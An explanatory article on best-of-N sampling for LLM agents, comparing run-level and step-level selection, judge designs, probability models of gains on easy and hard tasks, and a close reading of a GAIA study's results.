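# Best-of-N sampling for LLM agents on easy and hard tasks

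## How best-of-N sampling works for LLM agents

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better results from an AI model without retraining it. The model makes N attempts at the same task, or proposes N options for its next move, and a selector picks the one that looks best. This works because language models generate text partly at random, so a model that fails a task once may solve it on another try.

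An LLM agent is a language model that acts in steps. At each step it calls a tool or runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) reported that letting an agent try a task several times helped more on easy questions than on hard ones in GAIA, a benchmark of web-research questions. Later experiments have had conflicting results, partly because researchers sample different things, select among the samples in different ways and mean different things by "hard".

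### Runs and steps

Terminal-Bench is a collection of command-line tasks, each with its own computer environment and tests that check the outcome. One task, pytorch-model-cli, asks the agent to get a small neural network to read handwritten digits. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows two attempts at it by the same agent. In the successful one, the agent read the model's source file, installed a compiler, installed the small version of the PyTorch library that needs no graphics card, corrected one setting and finished. In the other, it installed a large package that the task did not need. The package filled the disk, and the agent then hit a compilation error.

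Each complete attempt is a run (also called a "trajectory" or "rollout"), and each action together with the computer's response is a step, or "turn". Runs on such tasks are fairly long. In *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026), a small open model, TMAX-9B, took a median of 21 steps per task on TerminalBench-Lite, a set of 100 terminal tasks for quick evaluation, and about 28 on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

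### Choosing among runs or among next actions

Run-level best-of-N leaves the agent alone until it has finished:

1. Start N fresh copies of the task's environment.
2. Let the agent work in each copy until it submits a result or hits a limit.
3. Show the finished runs, or only their results, to the selector.
4. Return the run that the selector picks and discard the others.

Step-level best-of-N intervenes while the agent works:

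1. Give the model the task and the history so far, and sample N proposals for the next action.
2. Have the selector pick one proposal before any of them executes.
3. Execute it and add the action and the computer's response to the history.
4. Repeat until the agent submits or hits a limit.

*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the step-level procedure. The task was to reorganise a dataset so that no directory held more than 30 files or folders. At the fifth step, the model made eight proposals. Six only prepared the software environment, and two wrote the reorganisation script. One of the two scripts would have put 30 folders and a file into the top directory, one item over the limit. The selector detected this and chose the other script, and the run passed. Without a selector, three of the model's four runs put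 330 files into one directory and failed.

Run-level selection needs N separate environments, and the agent has to finish every run before anyone can compare them. Separate environments are easy to set up for a benchmark but awkward on a user's laptop because, as Bhandari and colleagues point out, the machine is itself the environment and there is only one. Step-level selection needs one environment, but it also needs N proposals and at least one selector call at every step. A 21-step run with eight proposals per step needs 168 proposals.

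Trying all N proposals in copies of the current environment and keeping the best one often fails in practice, as Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) explain in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*. Coding agents usually work inside Docker containers, and tools for saving and restoring a running container do not reliably preserve shared memory or the links between background processes. Repeating all earlier commands in a new container is slow and may not lead to the same state, because commands can depend on the clock, on timing or on outside systems. A step-level selector therefore usually has to predict what a command will do, whereas a run-level selector can look at what happened.

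Step-level selection can prevent a mistake. If an agent fills the disk during a run, a run-level selector can reject that run but cannot stop the agent from filling the disk, and if all N runs go wrong, it has no good run to return. An intermediate form, used in *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026), first scores the single action the agent proposes and samples alternatives only when the score falls below a threshold.

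### Who selects

The most reliable selector is a test that checks the result. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues from GitHub, counts an issue as solved when the agent's change passes a test suite that the agent never sees. Researchers can use such hidden tests to check whether any of the N runs succeeded, but a deployed system doesn't have them. An agent can write its own tests instead, though these reflect the agent's misunderstandings. In another of Bhandari and colleagues' cases, the task was to merge user records and label conflicting values "source_a", "source_b" and "source_c". The selector rejected five proposals with the right labels because they wrote a script without running it, and chose one that ran its script but used the labels "a", "b" and "c". The output passed the agent's check against its own labels and the selector approved the submission, but it failed the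 official test. Without selection, the same model had solved this task in all four runs.

Majority voting returns the answer that most runs reached, so it needs no judge. It suits tasks with short answers that a program can compare, but is of little use for code, where two correct solutions rarely match word for word. It also fails when the correct runs are in the minority. Zhou, Xiong and Tan (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a selector for web-search agents that also reads the evidence each run collected. Choosing among 16 runs, the selector averaged 78.6% on three long-search benchmarks, 3.1 points above voting.

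Otherwise a model has to act as judge. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, observe that real users supply no reference answer, so a deployed agent must either vote or rely on a model's judgement. Kang and colleagues compare three ways of putting the question to such a judge:

| What the judge sees | Calls for eight candidates | Main difficulty |
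|---|---|---|
| One candidate at a time, which it scores | 8 | Scores from separate calls must share one scale |
| Two candidates, which it compares | 28 for all pairs | Many calls |
| The whole list, from which it picks | 1 | It must weigh every candidate in a single answer |

Tournaments that compare each candidate with only a few strong ones need fewer pairwise calls. The reduction is small with eight candidates and grows with larger pools.

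The way a judge model scores runs also affects how well it can tell them apart. Kwok and colleagues examined two runs on a task that asked for a faster version of a slow database query. Both runs produced a faster query. In the correct run, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. In the failed run, it tested its query only on a new database that it had created itself. A judge model that scored both runs from 1 to 5 gave them equal scores in 88 of 100 repetitions and preferred the correct run in the other 12. Kwok and colleagues then replaced the single score with an average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability that the model gave to each. On a 20-point scale, this removed the ties. The judge preferred the correct run 77 times and the failed run 23 times, whereas breaking the original 88 ties by coin toss would have selected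 the correct run about 56 times.

A selector can also be a model trained for the purpose, as in Zainullina and colleagues' work, or a full agent. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), an agent chose among five existing runs on each of 89 terminal tasks and picked a successful one on 80 of them. A selector that used the same model but only read the transcripts did so on 74.

### Measuring the gain

Four quantities describe what selection among runs achieves. Pass@1 is the share of single runs that succeed. Pass@N is the share of tasks that at least one of N runs solves, which is the score a perfect selector would reach. Headroom is pass@N minus pass@1. The captured share is the part of the headroom that a real selector obtains:

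captured share = (score after selection − pass@1) / (pass@N − pass@1)

Suppose that an agent makes five runs on each of ten tasks, with these results:

| Number of tasks | Successful runs out of five | Selector's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | correct |
| 1 | 4 | correct |
| 1 | 3 | correct |
| 1 | 2 | correct |
| 1 | 1 | wrong |
| 2 | 0 | wrong |

Thirty of the 50 runs succeed, so pass@1 is 60%. Eight of the ten tasks have at least one successful run, so pass@5 is 80%, which leaves 20 points of headroom over pass@1. The selector returns a correct run on seven tasks, so it scores 70% and its captured share of the headroom is 50%. All of the headroom comes from the four tasks with mixed results, because the selector's choice makes no difference on tasks that the agent always or never solves. Picking at random would score 60% on average, the same as a single run.

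Kwok and colleagues report that five runs per task by GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 gave a pass@1 of 83.1% and a pass@5 of 92.1%. Their selector reached 86.5%, gaining 3.4 of the 9.0 available points, or about 38%. Li and colleagues call the available gain that selectors miss the "verification gap".

The captured share of the headroom can be negative. When Kang and colleagues let a 4-billion-parameter model choose among three of its own runs, the score fell from 38.8% to 34.7%, so a random pick would have been better. Headroom grows with N because an extra run can only add solved tasks, so headroom from three runs is not directly comparable with headroom from ten.

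Headroom and captured share suit run-level selection, where all the runs are complete before the selector starts. Step-level selection changes the runs themselves, which changes both pass@1 and pass@N, so its success rate can exceed the unaided agent's pass@N. For step-level methods, the simple comparison is between the success rates with and without selection.

### Absolute and relative gains

Whether easy or hard tasks gain more from selection depends on the measure. If selection raises the success rate from 60% to 70% on easy tasks and from 10% to 15% on hard tasks, the easy tasks gain more in percentage points (10 against 5), but the hard tasks gain more in relative terms (50% against 17%). Selection also removes a larger share of failures on the easy tasks, 10 of every 40 compared with 5 of every 90 on the hard tasks.

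In Kang and colleagues' results, step-level selection with a specially trained selector raised TMAX-9B's success rate from 50.0% to 57.1% on TerminalBench-Lite and from 1.45% to 7.25% on FeatureBench-Mini, a set of large programming tasks. The first gain is larger in percentage points, but the second is larger in relative terms, a fivefold increase. The FeatureBench figures come from three runs on each of 23 tasks, so the rise is from one successful run to five. When the starting rate is near zero, a handful of runs can change the relative gain widely. Percentage points are steadier and show how many more tasks out of a hundred the agent completes.

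### What counts as a hard task

Researchers use "hard" in at least three senses. Often it is a label that people assigned to the task. For example, GAIA sorts its questions into three levels, and TerminalBench-Lite labels its tasks easy, medium, hard or extreme. These labels are the same for every model, but a task that people find difficult may not be difficult for a model.

"Hard" can also mean that a particular model seldom succeeds. Difficulty in this sense depends on the model. Without selection, TMAX-9B succeeded in 1.45% of its runs on FeatureBench-Mini, and the larger TMAX-27B in 17.39%. The cut-off also matters a lot. Bhandari and colleagues call 36 Terminal-Bench tasks hard because their larger model failed at least one of four runs on each, so a task that the model solves three times out of four counts as hard. Such a set can include many tasks with mixed results, where a selector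 has both successful and failed runs to choose from. A set of tasks that the model has never solved would show no headroom.

A task can also be hard because it takes many steps. Zainullina and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes the right decision 80% of the time. If it needs T right decisions in a row and cannot repair an error, it succeeds with probability 0.8^T, which is about 11% for ten steps and 1% for twenty. Real agents notice and correct some of their mistakes, so their success rate usually falls more slowly. The number of steps depends partly on the agent. Kang and colleagues sorted tasks by the number of commands each model typically ran, and the "long" group began at 25 commands for their smallest model and 19 for their largest.

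These senses of difficulty overlap but differ. A model may fail every time on a three-step question that depends on one obscure fact, while a long software installation may be routine. Studies also use different senses. The GAIA result relies on human labels, Bhandari and colleagues' hard set is based on observed failures, and Kang and colleagues group tasks by label in one analysis and by length in another. A finding that questions labelled hard gain little is therefore compatible with a finding that long tasks gain a lot.

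## What probability predicts for easy, middling and hard tasks

Best-of-N can improve results only on tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so the gain depends on how often the agent already succeeds. We can calculate that gain with elementary probability. Below, "easy" and "hard" refer to how often a particular agent solves a task, regardless of how people have labeled it.

### The gain from a perfect selector

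Let p be the probability that one run solves a given task. Suppose that the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one run on the task has no bearing on the result of another. All N runs then fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Subtracting the success rate of a single run leaves the gain from a perfect selector:

gain = 1 − (1 − p)^N − p

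The gain is zero when p is 0, because every run fails, and zero when p is 1, because the first run already succeeds. In between it rises to a single peak. The slope of the curve is N(1 − p)^(N−1) − 1, which equals zero at

p = 1 − N^(−1/(N−1))

With more runs, the largest gain occurs on harder tasks. It is 25 percentage points at p = 0.5 for two runs, 47 points at p = 0.37 for four, and 65 points at p = 0.26 for eight.

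| Success rate of one run | Gain from 4 runs (points) | Gain from 8 runs | Gain from 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9 | 6.7 | 13.9 |
| 5% | 13.5 | 28.7 | 51.0 |
| 10% | 24.4 | 47.0 | 71.5 |
| 25% | 43.4 | 65.0 | 74.0 |
| 50% | 43.8 | 49.6 | 50.0 |
| 80% | 19.8 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 95% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The gain is small on both very easy and very hard tasks, for different reasons. On a very easy task, it cannot exceed 1 − p, the failure rate of a single run, and a few runs remove nearly all of those failures. On a very hard task, it is roughly (N − 1) × p, which is small because p is small but grows almost in proportion to the number of extra runs.

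Whether easier or harder tasks gain more can therefore depend on N alone. Suppose an agent solves one task 60% of the time and another 5% of the time. With four runs, the easier task gains 37 percentage points and the harder one 13.5. The harder task gains more from 12 runs onward, and with 16 runs it gains 51 points against 40 for the easier one. An experiment with only a few runs per task can show larger gains on easy tasks even if its selector is perfect.

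Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, look at the benefit of one more attempt instead of the total gain. They define the hardness of a question as −1/ln(1 − p), which is the number of attempts needed for a 63% chance of at least one success. One more attempt adds most on questions whose hardness equals the number of attempts already made. After eight attempts, that means p near 12%, and the benefit stays above about a third of its maximum for p between roughly 2% and 33%. Questions above that range probably have a correct answer already, and those below it are very unlikely to get one from the next attempt.

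### Why an average success rate misleads

Benchmarks usually report one average success rate, but using that average as p in the formula gives too high a result whenever tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose one task has a success rate of 4% and another has 50%, for an average of 27%. Two tasks that both had a 27% rate would give a pass@4 of 72%. The actual pass@4 is 15% for the first task and 94% for the second, an average of 54%. The extra runs are mostly unnecessary on the second task, which usually needs only one or two, and four runs are usually too few for the first.

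A more realistic picture has many tasks spread over the whole range. A Beta distribution is a standard way to describe such a spread, and Beta(0.27, 0.73) has the same mean of 0.27. It is U-shaped, with about 40% of tasks below a 5% success rate. The chance that four runs on a randomly chosen task all fail is

(0.73 × 1.73 × 2.73 × 3.73) / (1 × 2 × 3 × 4) = 0.54

so pass@4 is 46% instead of 72%. The headroom shrinks from 45 points to 19.

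These numbers are close to those for a real model. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, each with 10,000 answers by the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The average success rate was 27%. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. With the measured success rate for each problem, the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. The Beta distribution above gives 58%.

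In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that any spread in task difficulty lowers pass@N below what the average success rate implies, and that a wider spread lowers it further. The spread also slows the gains from extra runs. If every task has p = 0.27, a little over two extra runs halve the share of unsolved tasks. With the Beta distribution, halving that share eventually requires multiplying the total number of runs by about 13. Tasks that the agent can never solve limit pass@N regardless of the number of runs.

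The ranking of two systems can therefore reverse as N grows. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark of laboratory planning for copying DNA, Anthropic's Opus did better than OpenAI's Sol on single attempts, but Sol did better with ten. Opus's successes were concentrated on fewer tasks. On the 50 tasks that asked for a laboratory protocol, Sol solved 33 at least once in ten attempts and Opus solved 29.

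The same caution applies to any group of tasks labelled "hard". If a group has a 10% success rate, the agent might have a one in ten chance of solving each task, in which case four runs and a perfect selector would raise the score to 34%. Or the agent might always solve a tenth of the tasks and never solve the rest, in which case selection could not raise the score. Counting the successes on each task over several runs distinguishes the two cases.

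### When a selector lowers the score

A real selector sometimes picks a failed run although a successful one was available. If c is the probability that it picks a successful run when at least one exists, then

score = pass@N × c

Best-of-N scores lower than a single run when c, the chance that the selector picks a passing run if there is one, is less than pass@1 divided by pass@N. Picking at random gives exactly this break-even value. In Kwok and colleagues' Terminal-Bench results, the break-even value was 90% and their selector's c was 94%. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) points out that pass@N is the ceiling whether or not the runs are independent, and that only better runs can raise it.

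With four runs, the break-even selector accuracy is 90% on a task the agent solves nine times in ten, 53% on one it solves half the time and 27% on one it solves one time in twenty. A selector can therefore be fairly inaccurate on hard tasks and still improve on a single run. But selection is also harder on these tasks, since the selector usually has to find one correct run among several wrong ones.

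Iyengar's model combines the two effects. Suppose that a selector accepts each correct run with probability t and each wrong run with probability f, then returns a random one of the runs it accepted. If it accepts none, the attempt counts as a failure. The chance of returning a correct run is

score = [tp / (tp + f(1 − p))] × [1 − (1 − tp − f(1 − p))^N]

The first bracket is the precision, the share of accepted runs that are correct. The second is the chance that the selector accepts at least one run, which approaches 1 as N grows. The score therefore levels off at the precision.

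The odds that an accepted run is correct (the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong) are t/f times the odds for a single run. A selector that accepts 90% of correct runs and 20% of wrong ones multiplies the odds by 4.5. If the agent succeeds half the time, that raises the odds from 1 to 4.5, a precision of 82%. If the agent succeeds 2% of the time, precision is only about 8%. The table gives the scores for this selector with eight runs.

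| Success rate of one run | Pass@8 | Score with the selector | Captured share of the headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 7% | 40% |
| 10% | 57% | 31% | 44% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 82% | 64% |
| 80% | 100% | 95% | 74% |

The selector judges individual runs equally well in every row. It captures a smaller share of the headroom on hard tasks because wrong runs outnumber right ones there, so it accepts more wrong runs. A low captured share on hard tasks therefore does not by itself show that the selector judges those runs less accurately.

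A judge that rejects too many runs also does harm when there are few runs. Iyengar examined a software agent that resolved 32.5% of issues on SWE-bench Verified with a single run each. Filtering those runs through a model that judged the code changes lowered the figure to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct changes and there was no second run to fall back on. Returning a run even when the judge accepts none avoids this loss.

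Selectors that return the highest-scoring run have a different limit. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) derives that, for independent candidates, the chance of returning a correct one approaches the share of correct candidates among those with the top score as N grows. More candidates always help if the share of correct candidates rises steadily with the score, but they can hurt if a few wrong runs look better than any correct run. Suppose that a tenth of all runs get the top score and 30% of those are correct, while half of the remaining runs are correct. A single run succeeds 48% of the time. With eight runs, the chance of at least one top score is 57%, and the selector succeeds on only 39% of tasks.

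Asking the judge several times does not reliably help. Iyengar used recorded verdicts from eight judge models on answers to two sets of questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one raised the final score by 4.8 points when there were 64 candidates. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it raised or lowered the score by at most 0.3 points. Majority voting helps when it lowers the acceptance rate of wrong answers relative to right ones, but a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

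### Majority voting and the modal ceiling

Voting among the agent's own answers can also lower accuracy. On a question with two possible answers, if the agent is right 60% of the time, a vote among three runs is right 65% of the time and a vote among nine is right 73% of the time. If the agent is right 40% of the time, the same votes are right 35% and 27% of the time. More runs make the vote more likely to return the answer the agent gives most often, even when that answer is wrong.

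With more than two possible answers, a correct answer can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers. Bay and Yearick state the general rule that, as the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer. Accuracy therefore approaches the share of questions on which that answer is correct, which they call the modal ceiling. On a question whose most common answer is wrong but whose correct answer sometimes appears, pass@N rises towards 100% while the accuracy of the vote falls towards zero.

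They measured the ceiling on published logs of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, which had answered each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 256 times. A single answer was correct about 27% of the time. At least one of the 256 answers was correct on 88% of the problems, but voting was right on only 45%, a level it reached after about 64 answers. Voting still beat a single answer overall because its gains on some questions outweighed its losses on others. On GSM8K, an easier benchmark of school word problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 77% with one answer and 87% with voting, and nearly every problem had at least one correct answer.

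The logs contain only single written answers to mathematics questions, with no agents, tools or multi-step runs. The argument about the mode also applies to any agent whose answers a program can compare, such as one that looks up a fact on the web, but the size of the gap may differ. It does not apply to a selector that can check answers in some other way. Brown (2025), in *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, found questions on which only one answer in 10,000 was correct. Such an answer can never win a vote, but a test that recognises it could still select it.

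When there are two possible answers, voting helps on questions the agent gets right more than half the time and hurts on those it gets right less than half the time, so the spread of difficulty matters here as well. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time on every question, a vote among three runs scores 78%. If it always succeeds on 70% of questions and always fails on the others, the vote scores 70%, the same as one run. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, shows that two runs per question are enough to tell whether voting is certain to help. A vote among three runs must beat a single run if pairs with exactly one correct run are more than twice as common as pairs with none. Liu tested the method on language tasks with two possible answers, where it separated settings that gained from voting from those with little to gain.

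### The correlation ceiling

Bay and Yearick also describe a second limit, which concerns how precisely repeated runs measure an agent's average success rate. Several runs on one task tell less about that average than the same number of runs on different tasks, because runs on one task share its difficulty. The correlation ρ between the results of two runs on the same task measures the effect. It is 0 when all tasks are equally hard and 1 when the agent either always or never solves each task. For N runs per task, the effective number of samples is

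N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As N grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ, the correlation ceiling. In published logs with 10,000 answers per problem from two Llama-3 models on GSM8K and MATH, ρ was between 0.41 and 0.61, so 10,000 answers to one problem gave about as much information on average accuracy as one answer each to roughly two different problems.

On any single task with p above zero, more runs keep raising the chance that one succeeds, so the ceiling does not mean that eight runs offer a selector only two real choices. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions of the same small model on the same problems and found almost no correlation (0.0007) between attempts beyond what the difficulty of the problem explained. For these mathematics answers, then, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N describes each problem well on its own, and the error comes from using one average p for all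 of them.

Changing the model does not necessarily produce very different attempts. Iyengar found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B tended to fail on the same MATH problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates. Mixing the two added 1.6 points to the score, compared with the 5 points it would have added if their failures had been unrelated.

### The chain-of-steps model

The formulas so far treat a run as a single event. For an agent, p is the outcome of many steps. With T steps that are each right with probability a, the model behind Zainullina and colleagues' example, in which one wrong step ruins the run, gives

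p = a^T

With per-step accuracy a = 0.95, a 20-step task succeeds 36% of the time and a 50-step task 8% of the time. Choosing perfectly among eight runs raises the success probability of a T-step task from a^T to 1 − (1 − a^T)^8. With a perfect choice between two independent proposals at every step, a step fails only if both are wrong, which has probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so the run succeeds with probability 0.9975^T. A weaker step-level selector might only halve the error rate, which gives 0.975^T.

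| Steps | One run | Best of eight runs, perfect selector | Best of two proposals at each step, perfect selector | Step-level selector that halves the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 97% | 95% | 60% |
| 50 | 8% | 47% | 88% | 28% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 5% | 78% | 8% |

Run-level selection works very well at 20 steps and poorly at 100, because it can multiply the success rate by at most N, while each additional step multiplies it by 0.95. For long tasks, perfect selection among eight runs helps as much as shortening the task by about 40 steps, regardless of the task's exact length. Step-level selection reduces the error rate itself, and halving that rate lets the agent handle tasks about twice as long with the same chance of success. It also uses less compute in this example, because two proposals at each of 50 steps make 100 proposals, while eight full runs take 400 steps.

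How far this advantage extends depends on the quality of the selector. The gain from eight runs peaks at about 26 steps, where p is near 0.26. The gain from step-level selection between two proposals peaks at about 62 steps with a perfect selector and at about 27 steps with the selector that halves the error rate. With the latter, the gain has fallen to 7 points at 100 steps. A poor step-level selector's mistakes also compound over a task. If it raises the error rate from 5% to 6%, success on a 20-step task drops from 36% to 29%.

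### Where the chain model departs from real agents

The model assumes that errors at different steps are independent, that every step has the same error rate, that the agent never repairs a mistake and that every mistake is fatal. The step-level figures also assume that the two proposals are independent. This last assumption can easily fail, because an agent that misunderstands the task may propose the same wrong action twice. If the second proposal is wrong in half the cases where the first is wrong, a perfect selector only halves the error rate, and success at 50 steps is 28% instead of 88%.

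Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, collected 2,518 agent runs on software, terminal and bioinformatics tasks, with human-checked labels for mistakes. After a first mistake, the agent still solved the task 30.5% of the time. Software agents often failed to notice an error but recovered because the environment returned useful feedback, whereas computer-use agents noticed the error but stayed stuck. If an agent repaired three in ten errors, its 50-step success rate in the chain model would be 17% instead of 8%.

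Errors also clustered. In the software and terminal runs, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. Some of this may reflect difficult tasks, on which all steps go wrong more often. Suppose that 5% of all steps are wrong and that an error is 12 times as likely after a wrong step as after a correct one. Only about 3.2% of the steps that follow a correct step are then wrong, and a 50-step run has a 19% chance of containing no errors, compared with 8% if errors were independent. Estimates based only on the average error rate per step therefore understate how often long runs go well.

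*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the independent-steps calculation on chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks, in which an agent works with simulated web services. GPT-5.5 solved 94.9% of the subtasks individually. If the steps were independent, it would solve about 35% of the 20-subtask chains, but it solved 72.7%. Across 19 models, the calculation gave 41.4% for the 20-subtask chains, while the measured rate was 74.4%, excluding chains that no model ever passed.

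Part of the gap comes from the grading. A chain passes if the final subtask and certain essential earlier results are correct, so the agent can skip some intermediate work or get it wrong without failing. Wan and colleagues suggest that the rest arises because a model that can handle the early parts of a simulated service can usually handle the later ones. The experiment does not separate the two causes. It shows that multiplying the success rates of separate subtasks can badly underestimate success on the whole task, but it does not provide a correct error rate per step to use instead.

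*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the product of step success rates as a baseline. With 99% success per step, this product falls below one half at 69 steps, but recovery and dependence between errors can change the real success rate. The paper adds a third state to the model, in which the agent has made a mistake but has not yet failed, and finds that success over long runs then depends mainly on how often the agent detects the mistake and recovers. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, also calls independent errors a useful starting assumption, and reports that runs tend to either go well or go completely wrong.

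These departures affect where to use extra computation. If agents repair many of their own mistakes, a step-level selector has less to prevent. If one mistake usually leads to several others, preventing the first helps more than preventing a typical one, and a selector that intervened only at risky steps could provide much of the benefit.

### Predictions that an experiment could check

Each of the main explanations for small gains on hard tasks leads to a different pattern in the data.

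| Explanation | Expected pattern on hard tasks | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Too few solvable tasks | Pass@N barely exceeds pass@1 | Count successes per task over many runs |
| Weak selection | Headroom is large but the captured share is low | Apply a better selector to the same saved runs |
| Attempts that fail alike | Headroom is small but grows when the attempts differ more | Vary the prompt or model and compare pass@N at equal N |
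| Accumulating errors | Success falls with length; step-level selection helps on long tasks where run-level selection does not | Lengthen tasks without changing the kind of step |
| Statistical noise | The difference between easy and hard tasks changes when the experiment is repeated | Use more tasks and compare methods on the same ones |

The first and third explanations are hard to tell apart from one set of runs, because both produce many tasks with no successes. An agent that fails all eight attempts may be unable to do the task, or it may be making the same avoidable mistake each time. Running the same agent more often only distinguishes a small p from a p of zero. If a different prompt, tool or model solves some of these tasks, at least those failures came from the way the attempts were made.

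Accumulating errors can also make solvable tasks look unsolvable. In the chain model, an agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time has a pass@8 of 5% on a 100-step task, although it is capable of every step. The task would seem out of reach judging by pass@N for complete runs, but step-level selection could still solve it. Comparing complete-run sampling with step-level selection on the same long tasks would therefore help distinguish accumulated errors from a shortage of solvable tasks.

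When the hard group is small, a measured gain may well be noise. With 50 tasks, one run each and a true success rate of 10%, the standard error is about 4 points, so a gain of 5 points is hard to distinguish from chance. If the correlation ρ between runs on the same task is 0.5, eight runs per task only reduce the standard error to about 3 points. Comparing results with and without selection on the same tasks is more effective, because the differences in difficulty between tasks largely cancel out.

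## The GAIA study: easy web-research tasks gained more than hard ones

*Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents*, a June 2025 paper by King Zhu, Hanhao Li and colleagues at the phone maker OPPO, found that best-of-N helps agents more on easy tasks than on hard ones. It compared several ways of sampling on GAIA, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the agent's model. Choosing among four complete runs raised the score by 11 points on the easiest questions, 6 on the middle group and 4 on the hardest. Choosing among four proposals at every step instead helped most on the hardest questions, adding 12 points there, compared with 3 on the easiest and less than 1 on the middle group.

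Both patterns are based on few questions. The hardest group has 26, so the 4 points amount to one extra question and the 12 points to three.

### GAIA's three levels

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) introduces 466 questions that people find simple but tedious. Answering them takes web browsing, reading files, looking at images or calculating. Each question has one short answer, so a program can grade responses by comparing text.

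| Level | Example | Answer | People's score | People's average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many patients took part in a trial on *H. pylori* and acne between January and May 2018, according to the US National Institutes of Health? | 90 | 94% | 7 minutes |
| 2 | Given a photo of a pint of ice cream, how far is its butterfat content above or below the US federal standard that Wikipedia gave in 2020? | +4.6 | 92% | 11 minutes |
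| 3 | Two astronauts appear in NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006. In the astronaut group of the one who looks smaller, who spent the least time in space, and how many minutes was it? | White; 5876 | 87% | 18 minutes |

GAIA's levels are based on how many steps and tools people needed to answer the questions. Level 1 questions generally take at most one tool and five steps, Level 2 questions take several tools and roughly five to ten steps, and Level 3 has no limit on either. These boundaries are loose, and the annotator who wrote the Level 1 example recorded eight steps. Still, the levels matched how difficult the questions were for machines in 2023, when GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins scored 30% on Level 1, 10% on Level 2 and 0% on Level 3.

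GAIA questions never require agents to do more on a website than click, so they never have to submit forms, upload files or make bookings. An agent can run four searches and discard three without changing anything, which makes the benchmark unusually convenient for sampling.

### The agent and its judge

Zhu and colleagues simplified smolagents, Hugging Face's open-source agent framework, to a single agent that writes code to call its tools. They tested it on GAIA's 165 validation questions, whose answers are public. Of these, 53 are at Level 1, 86 at Level 2 and 26 at Level 3.

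GPT-4.1 made four runs per question for run-level selection and four proposals per step for step-level selection. In both cases a judge model read all the candidates in one list. Its instructions for choosing among steps were to reward progress and efficiency and to penalise errors and repeated actions. They did not include checking facts against a source.

The step-level judge also received the observations that each candidate action produced. It could compare four sets of search results, whereas a judge of terminal commands usually has to predict what a command will do. Having the results makes step-level selection easier, so a gain on GAIA may not carry over to tasks where actions have lasting effects.

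### The results in percentages and in questions

The table adds the number of solved questions that each percentage implies.

| Method | All 165 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 55.76% (92) | 66.04% (35) | 58.14% (50) | 26.92% (7) |
| Best of four runs | 63.03% (104) | 77.36% (41) | 63.95% (55) | 30.77% (8) |
| Best of four proposals per step | 58.79% (97) | 69.23% (36) | 58.62% (51) | 38.46% (10) |
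| Beam search | 56.97% (94) | 69.81% (37) | 55.81% (48) | 34.62% (9) |
| Tree search | 55.76% (92) | 58.49% (31) | 62.79% (54) | 26.92% (7) |

Run-level selection solved 12 more questions than a single run: six at Level 1, five at Level 2 and one at Level 3. The number of solved questions rose by 17% at Level 1, 10% at Level 2 and 14% at Level 3, so the hardest level gained more than the middle one in relative terms. As a share of the questions the single run failed, the gains were 33%, 14% and 5%.

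Step-level selection solved five more questions than a single run, three of them at Level 3.

Beam search keeps the two most promising partial runs at each step and extends both. The tree search splits the work into separate subtrees and runs a beam search in each. Both need more judging than best-of-N over complete runs, but neither did much better overall than a single run. Zhu and colleagues attribute the weak results to the judge's errors, which affect the search at every step.

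Zhu and colleagues also tried reflection, in which a second model summarises the run and comments on it before the agent continues. With reflection at every step, the agent solved 91 questions, one fewer than the plain agent. It gained three at Level 1 and two at Level 3 but lost six at Level 2. With reflection only after steps that a judge had scored below 2 out of 10, it solved 93. With cut-offs of 5 and 8, it solved 86 and 88. They conclude that an agent should reflect rarely and at the right moment, but the best setting beat the plain agent by only one question.

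### What 26 questions can show

If the two scores are treated as separate samples, rough 95% confidence intervals for the run-level gain are 11 ± 17 points at Level 1, 6 ± 15 at Level 2 and 4 ± 25 at Level 3. The step-level gain at Level 3 is 12 ± 25 points. All four intervals include zero, as does the interval for the gap between the gains at Levels 1 and 3, which is 7.5 ± 30 points.

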